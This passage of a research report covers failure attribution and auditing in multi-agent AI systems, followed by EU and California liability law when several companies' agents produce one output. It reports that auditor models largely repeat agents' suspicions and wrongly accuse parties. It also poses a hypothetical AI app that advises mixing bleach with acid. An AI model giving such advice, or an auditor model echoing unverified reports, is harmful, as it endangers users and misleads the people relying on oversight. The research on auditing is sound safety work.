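The same model scored much higher, at 72.3% and 52.7%, with a method that first maps which earlier steps each step took information from. The method then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces their effects through the map. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of popular films at step 12, another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The method picked step 16, where the right information was available and an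 agent misused it.

### Fuller records and planted errors

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote, but not the full instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has full traces of 220 failures from three systems. Another successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so they knew where the failure began.

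| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (text runs), Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant, full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full trace and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The high scores on Who&When Pro are probably due largely to the benchmark itself. GLM-5.2 found the right step in 69.7% of its text runs just by reading the whole log, almost four times its rate on the original Who&When. Injected errors may be easier to spot than errors that develop naturally.

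On TraceElephant, removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system lowered the step score from 30% to 17% and the agent score from 66% to 54%. Full traces therefore help considerably, but the investigating model still missed most of the decisive steps. *ReCast* (2026) reports that runs from two of the three systems average 25 steps, so random guessing would find roughly 4%. The investigating model also had the correct answer to each task, and without it the step score fell to 26.1%.

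A more recent result improves on the agent score but not the step score. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model specifically for attribution while adapting its tools and instructions. The model identified the right agent in 70.8% of TraceElephant's cases and the right step in 28.9%.

Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of TraceElephant's three systems, the investigating model located 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails, while a failed web search is visible immediately.

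### Failures without a decisive step

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by a small Llama model and looked for an action that had made success impossible. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, when it could still have reached the goal. In other settings, the share of failures with such an action ranged from zero to 87%.

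A benchmark that requires one answer for every failure needs a convention for these cases. Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. On one set of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 96% of the time. That rule works much less well on Who&When, but always naming the first step is right in 16% of cases in its larger part. Attribution scores are therefore hard to interpret without the score of such a rule to compare them with.

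People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the source of an error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects several annotators' views of each failure, because annotators may reasonably differ about what an agent should have done. Suppose a factory records the wrong quantity and an inspector misses it. Under the Who&When definition, the factory's mistake is decisive. Under TraceElephant's rule, the inspector is at fault if catching such mistakes was the inspector's job, because the process could still have recovered until the inspector missed the mistake.

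### One defect in a six-step supply chain

Arslan avoids this ambiguity by planting one defect at a known step and asking only where it entered. The experiment simulates a supply chain with six steps, each handled by one agent: certifying raw materials, manufacturing, quality inspection, freight, intake at a distributor, and intake at a shop. Depending on the condition, the steps belong to one, three or six companies, and each agent can use only the tools and information its company provides.

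The defect enters at one of the first five steps and is either a quantity that contradicts earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent reports whether it found a problem, what kind it was, which step it suspects, and what evidence it has. The agents don't see one another's reports. An auditor running a different model then has to name the step where the defect entered, using either the reports or the original documents.

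Each case also ran without a defect to measure false alarms. The experiment used GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the supply-chain agents in separate runs, with 345,600 model calls for each.

Arslan tested for diffusion of responsibility by telling some agents that they were individually responsible for reporting problems and others that all the companies shared the responsibility. Before collecting the data, Arslan had registered the hypothesis that shared responsibility would reduce reporting more as the number of companies grew. The estimated growth in the reporting gap between the two groups was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and both confidence intervals include zero.

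This null result concerns whether the gap grows, so it doesn't rule out a constant effect. In an exploratory analysis, agents with individual responsibility were better at distinguishing defective cases from clean ones, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With GPT-4.1 Mini, however, the difference was clear with only the most emphatic of the three wordings.

### An auditor that repeats the agents' suspicions

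The auditor, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, relied heavily on the agents' suspicions. In 95% of the episodes where it read their reports, it named a step that at least one agent had suspected.

That worked reasonably well when one of the agents had suspected the right step, but in 59.5% of the GPT-4.1 Mini episodes in this comparison, none had. In those episodes, the reports misled the auditor. It found the true source in only 4.1% of cases when it worked from the reports, compared with 60.3% when it worked from the documents. Picking one of the five possible steps at random would be right 20% of the time, and always naming the fifth step would be right 31% of the time.

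For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding scores were 8.7% from reports and 69.4% from documents, but these cases made up only 27% of the episodes. When one of the agents had suspected the right step, the auditor scored higher with the reports (80.6%) than with the documents (69.1%).

The difference between the models comes mainly from how often they suspect the right step. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step in 95% of episodes, wherever the defect had entered. As with the judge that copied a risk score in the Bitcoin pipeline, the auditor's second opinion mostly repeated the first.

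### Deleting one line

Reports and documents differ in many ways, so Arslan tested the suspicions separately. The auditor read the same reports again with only the clause naming the suspected step deleted. In the table, a suggestion counts as correct if at least one agent named the true source.

| Supply-chain model | Agents' suggestion | Episodes | Auditor right with the clause | Auditor right without it | Change (points) |
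|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 5,864 | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Correct | 3,988 | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 2,407 | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 6,439 | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

Deleting the clause helped when the suggestion was wrong and hurt when it was correct. Arslan combines the two effects in a formula:

net change = P(wrong) × change when wrong + P(correct) × change when correct

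With the shares of wrong and correct suggestions in the table, this gives:

- GPT-4.1 Mini: 0.595 × 41.2 − 0.405 × 14.7 = +18.6 points
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0 = +0.7 points

Arslan's abstract describes the overall effect as "small by construction" because the two changes have opposite effects. That is true for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for GPT-4.1 Mini, because opposite effects cancel out only if their weighted sizes are similar. With these figures, deletion breaks even when about a quarter of the suggestions are wrong (26% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5). The actual share of wrong suggestions is close to that point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and far above it for GPT-4.1 Mini.

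Arslan also reports a smaller rise in overall accuracy for GPT-4.1 Mini than the formula predicts, though it still rises by 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The figures in the table imply a starting accuracy of 31%, so the overall figures seem to include other episodes, perhaps ones where no agent suspected any step. For Claude Haiku 4.5, overall accuracy rises from 63.2% to 63.5%, close to the prediction.

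Even with the clause deleted, the auditor did worse than it had with the documents. In the GPT-4.1 Mini episodes with wrong suggestions, it reached 45.2%, compared with about 60% with the documents. The gap is presumably due to information that the reports left out. The benefit of deleting the clause also depended on where the defect had entered. Without the clause, the auditor found 73.5% of the defects from the fifth step but only 21.9% of those from the first, so early errors were again the hardest to trace.

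### How firm the findings are

Only the test of responsibility wording was confirmatory, and it found no effect. Arslan planned the comparison between reports and documents in advance, but as a description, not a hypothesis test. The reports also differed from the registered plan, because the auditor was supposed to read messages between agents and this design turned out to have none. The split by whether an agent had named the true source and the deletion of the clause were both exploratory.

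The result for the deleted clause is still fairly convincing. The auditor read the same episodes with and without the clause, so differences between episodes can't explain the change, and a repeat with both versions in random order gave similar figures. Arslan also ran two further tests with rules fixed before collecting their data:

- Stronger auditors had the same weakness. With wrong suggestions from GPT-4.1 Mini, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. The gains with Claude Haiku 4.5's suggestions were smaller, at 8.5 and 30.5 points.
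- In a simulated software supply chain with six vendors, the gains were 47.7 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 61.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Deleting correct suggestions had no clear cost there, perhaps because the rest of the record was more informative.

The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the auditor and the setting. Arslan suggests keeping the agents' suspicions in a separate field that the system can hide from the auditor, rather than removing them everywhere. An auditor could also commit to an answer before seeing them, though the experiment didn't test this.

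The auditor's instructions also affected its accuracy. They originally stated that a defect had occurred. When new instructions allowed for the possibility that nothing was wrong, accuracy on a sample of defective GPT-4.1 Mini episodes rose from 26.0% to 38.2%, even though the reports still contained the agents' suspicions.

Arslan used the new instructions to test whether the auditor would accuse someone when there was no defect. The auditor accused no one in the 7,996 clean episodes where every agent had stayed silent. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, it accused an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini episodes and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 episodes. A company could therefore appear responsible in both an agent's report and the audit, even though the auditor had only repeated the report.

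### Flags for repairs and harm

Checking the work after every stage can reduce reliance on an auditor's judgment. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, did this for a chain of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and works through the problem, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer.

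A program compares each agent's answer with the correct one. It records a repair when the executor or the critic turns a wrong answer into a right one, and harm when either turns a right answer into a wrong one. When the final answer is wrong, the program attributes the error to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired.

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Flags | Source of the error |
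|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Harm by critic | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harm by executor | Executor |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Repair by executor, harm by critic | Critic |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | Planner |

The third row shows why it helps to check every stage. The planner made the first mistake, but the executor had already corrected it, so a developer who blamed the planner would look for the error in the wrong stage.

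The last row is more debatable. The program blames the planner even if the executor ignored the planner's answer and made an unrelated mistake. It also doesn't count the critic's failure to catch the error, though catching errors is the critic's job and TraceElephant's rule would blame the critic. A harm flag also doesn't prove that the exchange between agents caused the harm, since the executor might have given the same wrong answer without seeing the planner's.

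Barrak also compared simple pipelines with ones that had a structured handoff, which checks each agent's output and passes it on in a consistent format. Accuracy rose in 17 of 24 combinations of models and question sets, fell in five and stayed the same in two. In one case, two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents worked on programming questions before GPT-4o gave the final answer. This pipeline scored 71.7% without the structured handoff and 98.4% with it, while Gemini alone scored 99.2%.

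These gains come from the handoff, and possibly from its formatting alone. The flags are only a record and can't improve an answer the system has already given. Setting them also requires knowing the correct answer, so a developer can use them on test questions but usually not on live work. Even so, such tests could provide an estimate of each stage's reliability, which Arslan's formula uses to determine whether an auditor should see the agents' conclusions.

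### Measuring whether a record is complete

In live work, nobody has the correct answer in advance, so an investigation has to rely on the record. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose measures for checking whether a record is adequate for this. They argue that a system can't be accountable unless an auditor can reconstruct what it did, and divide this requirement into five questions.

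| Question for the auditor | Main measures |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary details kept for each |
| In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record, including retries, approvals and handoffs |
| Did the system follow the rules? | Share of rules for which the record can settle the matter |
| Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the original request to the tool that acted |
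| Can the auditor trust the record? | Four levels of protection, from none to digital signatures |

If the freight company's agent takes ten actions that matter for an audit and its log lists eight of them, the first measure is 80%. If each entry should have five details, such as the time and the quantity, but has four on average, the second measure is also 80%. Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if its main measures all reach minimum levels chosen for that use, so a company that chose low levels could call a poor record auditable.

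The third question has three possible answers, which are that the system followed the rule, that it broke the rule, or that the record is not enough to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that the record is never enough when the rule depends on a detail missing from all the relevant entries. For example, a rule might forbid shipping goods without the inspector's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the freight company broke the rule, even if the log lists thousands of shipments.

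Protecting the record against tampering matters most when companies have reasons to blame each other. At the lowest level of protection, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The next level prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. Above that, each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so the codes no longer match if someone later changes an entry. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the company that kept it. In Nian and colleagues' test, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a strong reason to go without such a record.

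Nian and colleagues tested whether such records are feasible and whether investigators can partly recover missing information, but not whether better scores on their measures lead to more accurate attribution. Arslan's results suggest that complete records are not enough, because the auditor often did better when the agents' reports left out the suspected step. A digital signature can prove that the inspection company filed a report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the company was right about where the defect came from.

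## Who is legally liable when several companies' AI agents produce one output

A person harmed by an error in the output may be able to get compensation without finding out where the error came from. Under the EU's new product liability rules, the victim can claim from the company behind the finished product. The companies then have to settle among themselves whose part failed.

Suppose a consumer in Germany asks a household advice app how to remove limescale from a shower. Company A's model proposes an acidic descaler mixed with bleach, and company B's judge model picks this over two harmless proposals. Company C built the system that connects the models, and company D sells it as an app under its own brand. The consumer follows the advice, breathes in the resulting chlorine gas, and spends a week in hospital. The harm comes to €60,000, including lost wages and compensation for pain.

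### Claims against the four companies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software as a product. According to the recitals in the full text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product even when it runs in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

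A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. An app that recommends mixing bleach and acid would probably fail this test. A notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't be enough to protect D, because under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

| Company | Likely role | What the consumer has to show, besides the injury |
|---|---|---|
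| A | Maker of a component | A's model was defective and made the app defective |
| B | Maker of a component | B's judge model was defective and made the app defective |
| C | Maker of the whole system inside the app | C's system was defective and made the app defective |
| D | Manufacturer, because the app carries its brand | The app was defective and caused the injury |

D is the easiest company to sue. Its liability covers every component that it built into the app or allowed others to build in, so the consumer doesn't need to know whether the fault lay in the proposal or the choice. If the app carried only C's name, D would normally be a distributor, liable only if no responsible company in the EU could be identified and D failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

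Claims against A and B are harder to win. A component maker is also not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the product around its component. If C prompted the judge model to pick the fastest method and never mentioned safety, B could argue that C's design was to blame. This argument would be weaker if B had sold the judge model as a safety filter, because courts have to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so.

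Companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, so the consumer can claim the full €60,000 from any one of them, but no more than €60,000 in total. If A's model were free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, A would not be liable, but C and D would still be liable for defects in it.

### Whether advice can be a defective product

All this assumes that bad advice can make software defective, which is unsettled. The recitals of the European Union's new product liability directive exclude information from the definition of a product, so the rules don't cover content such as the text of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive, in a case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. A health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and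 a reader who did so was hurt. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

D could argue that its app also only supplied information. The consumer could reply that a newspaper prints a fixed text, while the app produced its answer by running software, which according to the recitals can cause damage "through its execution". The recitals also state that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

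The consumer's argument seems better, because otherwise an AI system that produces only text could hardly ever be defective. But the *Krone* ruling makes the outcome uncertain. The difficulty would largely disappear if the agents had controlled a cleaning machine that mixed the chemicals itself.

### Proof when nobody knows which agent erred

The consumer has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. The European Union's directive makes this easier by letting a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the trace, once the claim is plausible. The order must be proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets.

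The directive's disclosure rule applies only to the parties in the case. If the consumer sues D alone and B holds the judge model's logs, national law determines whether the consumer can get them. A court can order a defendant to compile existing information into a new document, but it can't obtain logs that nobody kept.

Courts also have to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them:

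- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
- They presume the causal link if the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect. Breathing in chlorine is a typical result of mixing bleach and acid.
- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the claimant has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely.

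According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the causal link hard to prove.

The third presumption helps the consumer more against C and D than against A and B. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance that only A's model was defective, a 35% chance that only B's was, and a 25% chance that the only fault lay in how C combined them. In all three cases, C's system and D's app are defective, so both companies are liable, and the consumer can recover the full amount without knowing which agent erred, as long as C or D can pay. But if a court takes "likely" to mean more likely than not, the presumption doesn't apply to A or B.

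### Excluded harms and the start date

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't create a claim by themselves. In the flood example, residents could in principle claim for damage to their basements, but the council could not claim for the cost of the kerbs.

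The exclusion of financial loss matters for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Victims may still have claims under contract law or for negligence, but the directive's presumptions wouldn't help them.

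The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It originally covered only products from after 9 December, and the old directive covered those from before 9 December, so neither applied to a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

An app that was already on sale stays under the old rules, under which it was disputed whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A major update can change this because, under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as newly available from the time of the modification. If C replaced A's model with a very different one in 2027, the app might come under the new rules.

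Each member state must also pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

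If a country misses the deadline, a consumer there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the consumer may have a claim against the state for its delay.

### Who has to keep records and oversee the system

The EU's Product Liability Directive gives victims access to records but doesn't require companies to keep them. The AI Act does, but its main rules on logs and human oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

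Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. In the example, this is D. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hotel whose cleaners use the app, so a private consumer is not a deployer.

| Role | Records | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system to log events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it |
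| Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority |
| Component supplier | Agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs | No separate duty |

Developers of general-purpose models, probably including A, also have to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models.

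A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Leaseurope (2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The delay is meant to ensure that technical standards and support are ready first, according to the summary of the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

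Even then, D's app would probably be unaffected, because household advice is very different from the high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, which include exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. Falling outside the high-risk category would also weaken the consumer's position in court. The recitals to the Product Liability Directive call for a presumption of defect when a product can't log its operation, but only if the law requires that logging.

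D still has good reasons to keep a trace, because without one it would struggle to disprove a presumption or to show that A or B should pay.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has taken a much narrower approach. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI, which includes all four companies, from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

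The section doesn't make any of the companies liable. The consumer still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as a failure to take ordinary care, and each company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, D can argue that A supplied a bad model, though it can't blame the AI itself.

Blaming another company can reduce what the victim receives. Under a rule that California voters approved in 1986, defendants in negligence cases are jointly liable for economic losses, but each pays compensation for pain and suffering only in proportion to its fault. Suppose the consumer has $36,000 in bills and lost wages and $24,000 in pain and suffering, B is 25% at fault, and the other three companies are bankrupt. B owes $36,000 plus a quarter of $24,000, or $42,000, and the consumer never receives the remaining $18,000. Under the EU directive, any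 liable company could owe the full amount if national law allows compensation for pain.

Claims against the suppliers of AI components have also reached American courts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her son, who had been talking with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her pursue a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. This resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. The ruling did not decide whether Google was liable.

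### Dividing the bill

Suppose D pays the German consumer €60,000. The European Union's directive lets D seek money from the other liable companies, but leaves each company's share to national law. The table shows four possible results if all four companies are liable.

| Basis for the division | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €15,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Equal shares, but C has agreed not to recover money from B | €15,000 | €0 | €30,000 | €15,000 |
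| Equal shares, but C has agreed to cover D's losses | €15,000 | €15,000 | €30,000 | €0 |
| By fault, with A and B equally to blame | €30,000 | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |

The second row assumes that C has agreed to absorb B's share. The directive expressly recognises such agreements when the supplier of a software component is a small company, but these agreements don't affect the consumer's claim. The German and Slovak drafts left this provision out, according to an August 2026 update by the law firm Covington (2025). The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

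In the last row, the companies must establish which agent erred, which the consumer could avoid doing. Technical attribution still often fails to find the decisive step. Degrees of responsibility and Shapley credit could quantify each agent's share of responsibility, but the two can disagree, and the directive doesn't prescribe either for courts.

It is also unclear whether D could use the directive's presumptions against A or B. The presumptions exist to help people claiming compensation for harm, but D would be a company trying to recover a payment. If D can't use them, it may have to pay the consumer because a defect is likely, and then recover nothing because it can't prove whose defect it was.

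### Whether shared liability is fair

The main argument for shared liability is that the companies can deal with the uncertainty better than the victim can. They chose to combine their models, and they can insure themselves and negotiate access to each other's logs. Liability for the whole product also gives C and D a reason to test the finished system. Nobody in the ordinary sepsis teams had the specific job of testing the finished program, and many of their programs failed badly.

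In its opinion *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, drew attention to the financial burden that Germany's product liability reform places on manufacturers, especially component makers. The industry federation BDI argues in an entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), Germany's register of lobbying, that the reform tilts a balanced system against industry and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets better.

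The objection is weaker for component makers than it first appears, because B is liable only if its judge model was itself defective. But if it was, B might have to pay the full €60,000 for a part that earned it a few cents, and then bear the risk that the other companies can't repay their shares.

The objection is more persuasive for D, which is liable for models that it can't inspect or repair. D chose to put its name on the app and can in theory protect itself by contract, but a large model developer may offer only standard terms that cap what it owes business customers. The directive forbids contracts that limit a victim's rights, but not contracts that limit what companies owe each other. Much of the cost could therefore stay with D even when only A can fix the fault.

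European politicians are still debating whether to go further. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, which might have helped with some losses that the product rules exclude, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of AI companies. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the parliament's centrist groups were split over reviving such rules by late October.
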